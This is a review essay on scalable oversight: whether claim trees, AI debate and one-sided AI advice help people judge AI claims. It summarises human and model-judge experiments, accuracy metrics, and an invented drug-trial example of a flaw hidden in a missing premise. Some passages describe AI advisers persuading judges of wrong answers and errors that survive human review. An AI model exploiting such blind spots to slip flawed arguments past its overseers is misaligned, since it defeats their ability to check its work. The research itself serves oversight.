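# Do tree-structured arguments help people judge AI claims accurately?

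## What a tree-structured argument is and what it would mean for it to help

A tree-structured argument sets out a claim, the smaller claims that support it, and the evidence for each smaller claim. Researchers who study how people can supervise AI systems have taken up the format because a person may have to accept or reject the conclusion of an AI-generated argument that they could not have produced and do not have time to check in full. The researchers hope that someone who cannot judge the whole argument can still judge its parts. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask whether a user with limited time and effort can get good grounds for that decision by challenging selected parts of the argument.

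The worry goes back at least to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. It pointed out that an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find, and that an AI's account of the flaw may itself be flawed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem may be worse, because training an AI system on human approval tends to leave behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper lists splitting a hard task into easier ones as a possible remedy, but warns that existing methods may fail because they lack a good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same weaknesses.

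### The parts of a tree, with an invented example

Much of the vocabulary comes from Ought, a research organisation that ran an early experiment with human judges on claims about film reviews. A claim tree has a root claim at the top. Below it are subclaims or evidence, such as quotations, and each subclaim can have its own subclaims or evidence. The judge is the person who gives a verdict on the root claim and knows less than whoever made the argument. A step is one claim together with the subclaims or evidence directly below it. Depth is the number of levels of support below the root claim. A root claim with no support has depth 0, one resting directly on quotations has depth 1, and one resting on subclaims that rest on quotations has depth 2. In some experiments the judge is a language model, and those results are weaker evidence about people.

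The following example is invented. An AI system reads a 200-page report on a clinical trial with 1,000 patients, 500 on a new drug and 500 on a placebo. It claims that the drug reduced hospital admissions. A health official has an hour to decide whether to accept this, and the AI supplies a tree:

- Root claim: the trial shows that the drug reduced hospital admissions.
  - Subclaim A: the two groups were alike at the start.
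    - A1: a computer assigned patients to the groups at random (page 31).
    - A2: age, severity of illness and earlier admissions were nearly equal across the groups (page 48).
  - Subclaim B: the trial's count of admissions was clearly lower in the drug group.
    - B1: the count was 60 patients out of 500 on the drug and 90 out of 500 on the placebo (page 92).
    - B2: a gap this large would arise by chance in about 1 trial in 100 (page 95).
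  - Subclaim C: the count left no admissions out.
    - C1: hospitals sent in records for all 1,000 patients (page 71).
    - C2: two doctors, who did not know which patients had the drug, reviewed every admission on the list (page 74).

All six pieces of evidence are accurate. The flaw is in the step from C1 and C2 to C. According to a footnote on page 163, the trial team counted admissions only while a patient was still taking the tablets. Eighty patients stopped taking the drug because of side effects, and 35 of them were first admitted to hospital after stopping. Only 20 stopped taking the placebo, and 5 of them were later admitted. Counting these admissions brings the total to 95 in each group, so the root claim is false.

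This tree has depth 2 and four steps: the root claim with its three subclaims, and each subclaim with its two pieces of evidence. The root claim depends on all three subclaims, so one bad step is enough to make the argument fail. Other trees can tolerate a bad step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim that a statistical assumption is justified, which holds if most of the published papers in an area are correct and support it. If two thirds of the papers meet that condition, one bad paper doesn't change the conclusion.

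### Four uses of a tree

Proposals that sound alike put the tree to quite different work, and evidence about one use carries over badly to another.

The most modest use of a tree is to display an argument. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, built a program that turns a language model's reasoning into a graph of conclusions, premises, supports and objections, with branches the reader can open and close. One person still judges the whole argument. The official would see branch C next to A and B, which might make it easier to ask what went into the count, but would see no mention of page 163.

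A tree also lets several people divide the checking. Ought showed each participant only one step and asked, for instance, how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Some rule then combines the answers. In the drug case, one person would see only subclaim C, C1 and C2. Records for every patient, checked by two doctors, look like decent support, and a reasonable person could well accept the step.

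Irving and colleagues had a third use for the tree in mind, which was to guide what the debate turns to next. On a hard question, the full tree of points and counterpoints is too large to show anyone, so two opposed debaters follow one path through it. If both are strong debaters, the path they choose is evidence about the rest of the tree. In the protocol that Li and colleagues propose, one debater splits the claim into subclaims, and the other either picks a subclaim to dispute or objects that the split is too sensitive to small errors. After enough rounds, a human judges the one remaining subclaim without needing to see the full tree. If the official had time to check only one of the four steps and picked it at random, she would have a one in four chance of picking the faulty one. An opponent who knew about page 163 would direct her to step C, but one who had missed the footnote might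 do no better than a random pick.

In the remaining use, software scores the tree. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application in which a language model writes up to four arguments for a claim and up to four against it, and can add arguments for and against those. The tree stops at two levels to avoid overloading users. The model gives every argument a base score between 0 and 1. A formula then adjusts each argument's strength according to the strength of its supporters and attackers, ending with the root claim. The related pipeline in *MArgE* (2025) counts the claim as true if its final strength is 0.5 or more. ArgLLM-App users can change a base score with a slider or add an argument, and the application recalculates. But if none of the model's attacking arguments under C covered the missing admissions, high scores for C1 and C2 would still raise the root claim's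 strength.

### What the tree has to beat

A tree helps if judges who use it reach correct verdicts more often than judges in a stated comparison condition. Whether it helps therefore depends heavily on which condition is chosen.

The weakest test of a tree-structured argument is whether people judge more accurately with it than with no argument at all. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) included "naive" judges, who saw a reading-comprehension question and two possible answers, but not the story or any argument about it. Their score indicates what people can guess or already know. If judges score higher with a tree, it has conveyed some useful information, but a few well-chosen quotations might have done the same.

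One-sided advice, which researchers call consultancy, should be a harder baseline to beat. A single adviser argues for one answer, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Khan and colleagues assigned the adviser its answer, which was wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which used language models as judges, argues that this can make consultancy artificially weak, because the adviser may have to defend an answer it would not have given. In the paper's "open" version, the adviser argues for its own answer. A margin over consultancy therefore means little unless the reader knows which version the experimenters used.

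Any claim about the tree format itself needs a comparison with the same content as plain text. Otherwise, the tree might do better simply because it contained more evidence. Wang and colleagues generated their graph and their text from the same argument map, so both groups of participants saw the same reasoning.

Another baseline is free-form debate, where two debaters argue for opposite answers in ordinary turns and the judge reads the whole exchange. In recursive debate, one side splits a claim into subclaims and the dispute moves down to one of them, repeatedly, until the judge can check what is left. Recursive debate has to beat free-form debate to show that this structure helps, because an opponent can bring up page 163 in an ordinary exchange too. If recursive debate beats one-sided advice but only ties with free-form debate, the improvement comes from having an opponent.

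Any comparison has to give judges the same amount to read in each condition. Khan and colleagues capped every transcript at 900 words, so debaters got 150 words per argument and a lone consultant got 300.

### Accuracy and its relatives

Suppose the official rules on 100 claims from the same AI system, of which 60 are true and 40 are false.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
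| Claim is true | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Claim is false | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here (48 + 26) / 100, or 74%. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, here 48 / 62, or 77%. Recall is the share of true claims that the judge accepts, here 48 / 60, or 80%. Over-trust is the share of cases with a wrong AI answer or rationale in which the judge accepts it, here 14 / 40, or 35%.

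Reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. As Zhang and colleagues note, each additional check guards against false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. A judge can therefore achieve high precision by rejecting nearly everything. In one analysis of the film-review experiment, using judgments from people who had seen only the root claim, Ought chose cut-offs after the fact to favour precision. The resulting rule accepted two true claims and no false ones, for a precision of 1.0, but it rejected 23 true claims, for a recall of 8% and an accuracy of 55%.

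Studies define over-trust differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI advice and found several definitions. Some studies count every case in which a person ends up with the AI's wrong answer. Others, such as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), count only the cases in which the person first answered correctly and then switched. Only the first definition counts someone who was wrong at the start, read bad advice and stayed wrong.

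A well-calibrated judge is right about 80% of the time on the verdicts she gives with 80% confidence. One common summary of calibration, the Brier score, squares the gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one) and averages the result over all verdicts. Lower is better. A wrong verdict given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, while a correct one scores 0.01. Answering "50%" every time gives exactly 0.25. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that human judges scored 0.231 after a debate about a Covid-19 claim and 0.335 after one-sided advice from a single adviser, which is worse than answering "50%" every time.

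### Why accuracy needs the share of true claims

The official's 74% sounds respectable. Somebody who accepted all 100 claims unread would have scored 60%, so her judgement added 14 points.

The official's accuracy and precision depend on what share of the AI's claims are true, even if her skill stays the same and she still accepts 80% of true claims and 35% of false ones. If 90% of the claims are true, her accuracy is 78.5%. Someone who accepts every claim without reading anything gets 90%, with an over-trust rate of 100%, and so is the better judge by accuracy alone. If only 10% of the claims are true, the official's accuracy is 66.5% and her precision falls to 20%, meaning that four in five of the claims she accepts are false.

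The same arithmetic applies to medical screening. Von Felten and colleagues cite breast-cancer screening in which a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of women without cancer. Since about 1% of the women screened have the disease, only about 7% of those who test positive once have it. People, including physicians, often guess a much higher figure. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is.

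Published experiments on AI advice have the same problem. Wang and colleagues gave each participant 15 questions, 5 of them with an incorrect rationale. A participant who went along with every rationale would have scored 10 out of 15 on their measure of appropriate trust without catching any errors. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1 as their main measure instead of accuracy, because accuracy rewards a judge that defaults to one verdict. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for the true claims and the F1 for the false claims. In the table, the official's macro-F1 is 0.73 and that of the person who accepts everything is 0.375, a much wider gap than the one between their accuracies of 74% and 60%.

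In many experiments the adviser is wrong half the time, so a judge who accepts every claim is right only 50% of the time, and the results are easy to interpret. An AI system in ordinary use may be wrong far less often, and nobody knows the exact share in advance. Recall and over-trust change less than accuracy or precision when the share of wrong claims changes, but only if judges stay equally alert when errors are rare.

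## How accurate people are with ordinary debate and one-sided advice

Since 2022, several groups have measured how often people pick the correct answer from two options after reading a debate. Accuracy ranged from under 60% to 88%, depending heavily on the task and on what the judge could see. None of these experiments used a claim tree, so their results are the baseline a tree has to beat.

### The early experiments with hidden stories

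The early experiments mostly used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Someone who has read the text can check an answer, while someone who hasn't must rely on what others say about it. This makes QuALITY an easy way to simulate a person supervising an AI system that knows more than they do.

The first results showed no benefit from debate. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew the text write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Other people, who had not read the whole text, then chose between the two answers. The arguments did not make them more accurate, although passages that people had selected from the text did. *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*, a follow-up the same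 year, added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts*, got a better result from longer debates between skilled humans, who could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, note that debate stopped helping in that experiment when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

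A year later, Khan and colleagues found that AI debaters did help human judges, who reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for naive judges, who read no argument. This 28-point gain is not comparable to the 10-point gain in the 2023 experiment, which was measured against one-sided advice rather than no argument.

### Covid-19 claims and people with firm opinions

Few people have strong feelings about a story they have never read. Rahman and colleagues wanted judges who did have opinions, so they screened 650 people and chose 68, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones. The claims, 121 in all, came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific papers. A typical one says that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. (The researchers also tried climate claims, but only with language models as judges.)

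Each judge first called the claim true or false. Then either two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds (debate), or one copy argued for an assigned side that was right half the time (consultancy). The AI advisers could cite reference documents, and the judge could question them. In the 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In the 448 consultancy sessions, it stayed roughly the same, going from 61.4% to 60.0%.

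Most of debate's 10-point lead over one-sided advice came from people with mainstream views. Their accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% with one-sided advice and rose to 71.1% with debate. Both formats made sceptics more accurate, and the 4.7-point difference between the formats could easily be chance (p = 0.2). People with mainstream views also switched from a correct answer to a wrong one less often in debates (8.6%) than in sessions with one-sided advice (22.9%).

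Based on the published breakdown of the consultancy sessions, judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth. When it argued for a falsehood, they were right in about 37%, an over-trust rate of 63%. Consultancy scored 60% overall because the experimenters made the adviser wrong half the time. If judges reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would be right in about 79% of cases, more often than the debate group. The two formats would be equally accurate with an adviser that was right about 70% of the time.

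Debate's lead in overall accuracy therefore depends on a design choice that few real advisers would match. One-sided advice still isn't a good way to supervise an AI system, because it would let most wrong answers through.

### When the AI is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues designed the two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025) around that problem. The AI's own answer was right on 75% of the questions, and they told people that it was usually but not always right. This setup is close to "open" consultancy, where the adviser argues for its own answer.

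In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. They guessed, chatted with a GPT-3.5 model for as long as they liked, and answered again. Before the chat, half of them also read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, which amounts to a one-round debate.

Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying its answers. Those who had read the two arguments finished at 73% and the others at 69%, though the planned test found no reliable difference in how much the two groups improved.

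On the one question in four where the AI's answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001). An opposing argument ought to help in these cases, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. Across both groups, people got only 72 of these 192 cases right. They accepted the wrong answer in about 62%, nearly the same share as in the Covid-19 consultancy sessions. In 20 of the 72 cases people got right, the chat model had switched to supporting the correct answer. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several questions, or did both.

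The second study gave people far more time and better pay. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent around 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the freelancers also got a list of questions to look up, written by GPT-4, such as what a particular Lojban word means. The list did not help, as people with it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert.

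A small comparison group of ten people used web searches without seeing the AI's answer. They also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are far too few to conclude that the AI's answer did harm, but there is other evidence that it influenced participants' research. After looking things up, participants were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This was also true of those who stood to earn $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. For example, someone who confirms three details in an AI's answer may come to trust its conclusion even though a fourth detail is wrong.

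They also warn that the effect could arise without formal advice, whenever the judge knows or can guess the AI's conclusion. A claim tree seems vulnerable to this because it puts that conclusion at the top.

### The largest recent experiment

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, exoplanets and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers recruited about 690 people and analysed the answers of 507. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built supersonic aircraft, which let the researchers balance those who started with the right general belief against those who started with the wrong one. Participants then chose between two more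 specific statements, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely funded research into them.

Next, 92 people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, about the specific statements. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Another 80 people questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned answer. Nobody was allowed to look anything up, and each person judged only one case.

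Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Accuracy in the consultancy group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with about as many people switching in each direction. Yet the consultancy group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than in the debate group.

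The debate result is encouraging, but the 16-point gain probably overstates the effect. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, and people who start that low may move back towards 50% after reading almost anything. Their final score of 53 correct answers out of 92 is also not very high, since guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The debate and consultancy groups' final scores differ by 9 points, a gap that chance would produce about one time in four. Debate's lead grows to 19 points if one compares the changes in score, but the groups' different starting points affect that comparison.

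Two other groups in the same project give a steadier estimate. They read debates and answered alone before a discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group of 127 people and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, of 105. Neither gain is statistically significant by itself. Across all three groups, correct answers rose from 157 out of 324 (48%) before the debate to 190 (59%) afterwards, so a gain of about 10 points seems the fairest summary.

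Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the evidence is weak because the final score is not reliably above chance.

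One weakness of the answer key is that the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no specialist in the subjects checked them. For example, they counted as true the general statement that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which a careful reader could dispute.

#### Several judges

The same project tested whether groups do better than individuals. To test voting, the researchers afterward sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority vote. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident members' votes raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%.

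Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this. If three people judge independently and each is right 59% of the time, their majority will be right about 63% of the time. Voting helps because individual mistakes partly cancel out, but it would add nothing if everyone had fallen for the same bad argument.

Discussing a debate did not clearly improve accuracy in either of two experiments. In one, people read a debate and then talked it over in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose by 5 points. In the other, each person discussed the debate with two language models, one arguing each side. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

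Judges' confidence somewhat predicted their accuracy, though. Of those whose confidence after the debate was at least 75 out of 100, 74% were right. An overseer could accept confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking, but this would leave many cases unsettled.

### Why hidden information matters

In the story experiments, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge didn't have. In the version with AI debaters, software confirmed that each quotation appeared in the story. A single quotation can settle a question in that setting, and the judge can rely on it without trusting the debater who supplied it. So these experiments partly measure how well debaters find evidence. The first of the 2022 experiments supports this, since well-chosen passages helped people when arguments did not.

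If the judge can already see everything, a debater can only point out something the judge has overlooked or misunderstood. The judge then has to work out whether the objection is right, which takes some of the same skill the judge lacked to begin with. In the invented drug trial, an opponent who quotes the footnote on page 163 gives the official a fact she did not have. If she had already read all 200 pages, the opponent could add only the reasoning that connects the footnote to the count of admissions. That reasoning might still help, because people miss connections, but she would have less to gain.

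The technology questions fall somewhere in between. There was no hidden document, but the AI debaters almost certainly knew more than the judges, who had no way to check their claims. In the first round of the supersonic debate, one side said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, while the other argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A reader who has never heard of Concorde has only two confident, opposing statements to go on.

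This could be why accuracy there was about 59%, far below the 88% in the story experiment with AI debaters. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure, including the questions, the models and the people. Still, the comparison suggests that a tree is more likely to help judges if its lowest level consists of quotations they can verify rather than bare assertions.

### Language models as judges

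Experiments that use language models as judges provide weaker evidence about people, but they make it far easier to vary conditions, and they have tested the effect of hidden information more directly.

Kenton and colleagues ran nine tasks with 128 questions each. On three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge did not. The rest, which included mathematics, logic and general knowledge, had no hidden material. When the experimenters assigned the answers to defend, debate beat consultancy on every task. Debate clearly beat a judge that answered alone only on the tasks with a hidden article, and on the others its advantage was small or absent. Even on the hidden-article tasks, judges did better when they got the article itself.

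They also let the AI choose which side to defend. Without an opponent, the AI convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge was much better at spotting a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one. Recchia and colleagues saw a similar pattern in people, although their human judges did no worse when the AI was right.

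#### Debate can help without hidden information

Elasky and colleagues showed that debate can help language-model judges who see all of the material being debated. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer in every condition.

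Adding the critic raised macro-F1 (the average of the scores for true and false claims) by 7 to 16 points over open consultancy for three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference for the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers.

The successful pairings differed from the unsuccessful ones in two ways. The critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer, and the judge checked what the critic said, for instance by working through a suggested input to see whether the program failed. In transcripts of full debates where the judge reached a correct verdict, the successful judges had done their own checking at least 91% of the time, compared with 31% and 53% for the other two. The unsuccessful judges tended to summarise the critic's objection as one more opinion. These differences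 plausibly explain the results, but with only five pairings, the explanation needs testing on more models.

So an opponent can help by having information the judge can't see, or by being more skilled at finding errors. In both cases, the opponent helps only if the judge can use what it says.

Recent results from Carro and colleagues show that debate can easily fail to improve accuracy. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew most of the answers already, so they had little to learn from the debates but could still be misled by them.

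Language models that imitate people can judge more accurately than real people, so they are not a safe substitute for human judges. Rahman and colleagues gave models the backgrounds and Covid-19 beliefs of particular kinds of people. After debates, these models scored 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for real people. But on the technology questions, models told to hold a general belief, right or wrong, mostly scored between 50% and 61%, near the human figures.

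### What the first message implies for deeper arguments

Elasky and colleagues also tested showing the judge only the proposed answer and the critic's opening position. The result was statistically indistinguishable from that of a full debate. On the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict as in the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, so almost everything the critic contributed was in its first message.

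Extra rounds also did little in other experiments. The second round in 2022 didn't help human judges, and Kenton and colleagues found that changing the number of turns barely affected their language models. The evidence for people is slight. The Covid-19 and technology experiments both used three rounds throughout, so they cannot show which round was responsible for the results.

Further levels of argument could still be useful. A rebuttal usually returns to the same question, whereas each new level in recursive debate moves to a narrower one. The programming and logic tasks also suit short exchanges unusually well. If a critic names an input on which a program fails, a capable judge can test it immediately, so the question needs no further breaking down. A second level could matter when the judge cannot check the first objection. In the drug example, the AI might reply to the footnote that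 admissions after a patient stops treatment should not count. The official would then need help with the narrower question of how trials should count such patients. None of the experiments in this section tested that situation.

These results mean that argument trees need stronger evidence to justify their use. A deep tree takes the judge more time than a single objection, so it should improve accuracy more than the much quicker arrangement of one answer, one good criticism and a verdict, not just more than one-sided advice. It should do so on claims that people can't settle with the quicker arrangement.

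The table gives the human results. All the questions had two options, so guessing scores about 50%.

| Study | Task and judges | What the judge lacked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 (two experiments) | Questions about long texts; human-written arguments | A full reading of the text | No reliable gain from one or two rounds of argument |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Questions about long texts; human debaters | The text, apart from quotations | Debate 84%; consultancy 74% |
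| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Questions about long texts; AI debaters | The text, apart from quotations | Debate 88%; no argument 60% |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | Covid-19 claims; 68 people, 896 verdicts | The advisers' reference documents, apart from what they cited | Debate 70.1% (from 63.2%); consultancy 60.0% (from 61.4%) |
| Recchia and colleagues, 2025, first study | Law, medicine and Lojban; 192 people | Specialist knowledge | Chat plus two opposing arguments 73%; chat only 69%; AI alone 75% |
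| Recchia and colleagues, 2025, second study | Law, surgery and Lojban; 106 people with web access | Specialist knowledge | AI answer plus research questions 73%; AI answer only 74%; AI alone 75% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026, single judges | Technology claims; 92 people in debate, 80 in consultancy | Specialist knowledge and any means of checking | Debate 57.6% (from 41.3%); consultancy 48.8% (from 51.3%) |
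| Carro and colleagues, 2026, majority votes | Technology claims; 72 groups of three | Specialist knowledge and any means of checking | Debate 62.5% (from 43.1%) |

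## Breaking a claim into parts that a person can check

In the experiments above, debaters argued about a claim as a whole. A claim tree requires someone, usually the AI system that made the claim, to split it into parts first. A bad split can mislead even a judge who checks every part carefully.

### How to build a tree

Breaking a claim into parts starts with a precisely worded root claim. "The drug works" is too vague to check. "The trial shows that the drug reduced hospital admissions" is better, but it doesn't specify which admissions count. If the official had asked about admissions among all 500 patients in the drug group, including those who stopped taking it, the AI would have had to address the footnote on page 163.

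The next step is to list subclaims that would together establish the root claim. Fact-checking research offers some useful rules for this. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) instructs a language model to cover every relevant aspect of the claim, avoid overlap and side issues, and write each part as a clear yes-or-no question. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) adds a check that each subclaim makes sense by itself. "They reviewed it twice" fails this check because a judge who sees only that line can't tell who reviewed what.

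The next step is to test whether the subclaims are enough to prove the root claim, by assuming they are all true and trying to describe a situation in which the root claim is still false. In the drug tree, subclaims A, B and C could all be true and the root claim false if hospital staff knew which patients were on the drug and gave them extra care. So the tree needs a fourth subclaim, that both groups received the same care apart from the drug. The same test applies at every lower level of the tree.

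A part needs no further splitting once the judge can check it directly. Anyone can open page 92 and see whether it gives 60 and 90 admissions. For other parts, the stopping point depends on the judge. A statistician can check B2, the claim that chance would produce such a gap in about 1 trial in 100, but an official without that training can only confirm that the figure is on page 95.

Most automated fact-checking involves the easier job of splitting a compound sentence into the facts it states. Language models do this fairly well. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking long answers to veterinary questions, examined 120 machine-made splits and found problems in 11. Most were minor, such as a slight change of meaning, and none of the splits left out anything the original sentence stated. But an argument also depends on things the claim never mentions, such as how a trial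 team counted admissions.

### Three places where an error can sit

The simplest error is false evidence. Suppose page 92 gave 85 admissions in the drug group, but the AI copied the number as 60. The judge can catch this by opening the page.

In a bad inference, the evidence is accurate but doesn't support the claim above it. Suppose the AI's only evidence for subclaim A, that the two groups were alike at the start, had been that each had 500 patients. Groups of equal size can differ in every other way, and the judge can see this without opening the trial report.

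The actual flaw in the drug tree is a missing premise. Complete hospital records (C1) and a careful review (C2) show that the count left out no admissions (C) only if the trial team also counted admissions after patients stopped taking the tablets. The tree doesn't mention this condition, and the team didn't meet it. The step is therefore a bad inference, since C doesn't follow from C1 and C2, but it differs from other bad inferences for the judge because nothing in the step reveals the problem.

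That makes a missing premise the hardest error to notice. The judge has to think of the premise unprompted, because there is no source or statement to check. Confirming all six pieces of evidence could even make the official more confident, through the same confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues saw in their freelancers.

Fault trees are diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people to evaluate trees of reasons why a car might fail to start. According to the abstract, people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". They also saw a branch as more important when it was split into two, so whoever draws a tree can shift a judge's attention without stating anything false.

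Adding a branch for "anything else" only partly solves the problem. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) reports that when researchers remove branches, people don't move all of the missing probability to the catch-all branch. People in these experiments estimated what could go wrong rather than judging arguments, but the difficulty seems likely to carry over. Ought's judges also missed errors in film-review trees.

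### Learning which splits help people

The rules above come mostly from common sense. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, instead measured which splits helped people and used the results to produce better splits. GPT-4 wrote programs for difficult programming problems, a language model divided each program into smaller functions that each did one subtask, and a person tried to repair it.

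Their measure of helpfulness, which they call assistive value, rewards both the quality of the repair and its speed:

assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ q(t) dt

q(t) is the share of tests that the program passes after t minutes of repair, and T is the length of the period measured. The measure is the area under the graph of q(t) from 0 to T. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests until the person finds the bug, and then passes all of them. Over an hour, the score is 0.4 × 20 + 1 × 40 = 48 if the person finds the bug after 20 minutes, and 0.4 × 40 + 1 × 20 = 36 if they find it after 40 minutes.

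To train the system, Wen and colleagues generated five different splits of each program. People repaired the programs and commented on how the split had helped or hindered them. The researchers then picked five pairs in which one split had clearly worked better and the comments explained why. They put these pairs into the prompts of three language-model components. One criticised a new split, another rewrote it in response, and the last chose the most promising version. The five pairs were enough, so the researchers did not need to retrain GPT-4.

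Thirty programmers, 11 of them experts, spent 177 hours on the study, which had a test set of 30 problems. Without a split, experts fully repaired 56.7% of the programs and non-experts 30%. With the learned splits, experts repaired 90% and non-experts 63.3%, so non-experts with the splits did about as well as experts without them. The splits also cut the time non-experts took to reach an average test score of 68% from 40 minutes to 12. The gains came mainly from hard problems. The learned splits also worked better than a mechanical rule that put every loop and every if-statement in its own function.

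When people predicted which of two splits would help more, without doing the repair, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4, with the example pairs in its prompt, was right 78.1% of the time. Asking people which claim tree looks clearer is therefore probably a bad way to choose between trees.

These effects are large, but they are on how well people repair programs rather than how well they judge whether a program is correct. The researchers left out every program that already passed all the tests, so every program in the human study was broken and nobody had to decide whether to accept one. The study therefore can't show whether splitting reduces over-trust. The programmers could also try their repairs on sample tests, while a health official reading a trial report has no similar way to check a conclusion.

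Wen and colleagues did test verdicts, using language models as judges. On one set of problems, GPT-4's accuracy in judging its own programs rose from 10.2% to 42.9% with the learned splits. But about 82% of the original programs were faulty, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored at least 82%. GPT-4 may simply have become more willing to reject programs.

The paper left the study of subtle errors, which people tend to overlook, to future work. Elasky and colleagues' later programming experiment did measure verdicts, but it used no human judges and didn't split the programs, so it doesn't settle whether splitting a program helps a person decide if it is right.

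### Splitting claims for human fact-checkers

Fact-checking offers more direct evidence because people have to give verdicts. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020), Fan, Piktus and colleagues gave people a short list of questions and answers about a claim before they checked it. To create training examples, paid online workers read professional fact-checks and wrote two to five questions that retraced the investigation. A second group removed questions that merely restated the claim, and workers could add more if the existing ones seemed insufficient, which is a simple version of the sufficiency test.

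Other online workers then judged 500 claims as true, false or in between, using a search engine that blocked fact-checking sites. The briefs raised their accuracy by 10% compared with the search engine alone and cut the average time from 8.8 minutes to about 7. Graduate-student volunteers, who judged 100 claims and spent about twice as long on each as the online workers, were 4% more accurate and about 20% faster with the briefs.

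It is hard to say how much of this came from the splitting, because the briefs also supplied evidence that people with only a search engine had to find for themselves. Short encyclopedia introductions to the people and things named in a claim also improved accuracy, even though they didn't split the claim. A single relevant passage did not improve accuracy. The human-written briefs were the best, but their writers had already read how a professional settled the claim, which someone splitting a new claim can't do.

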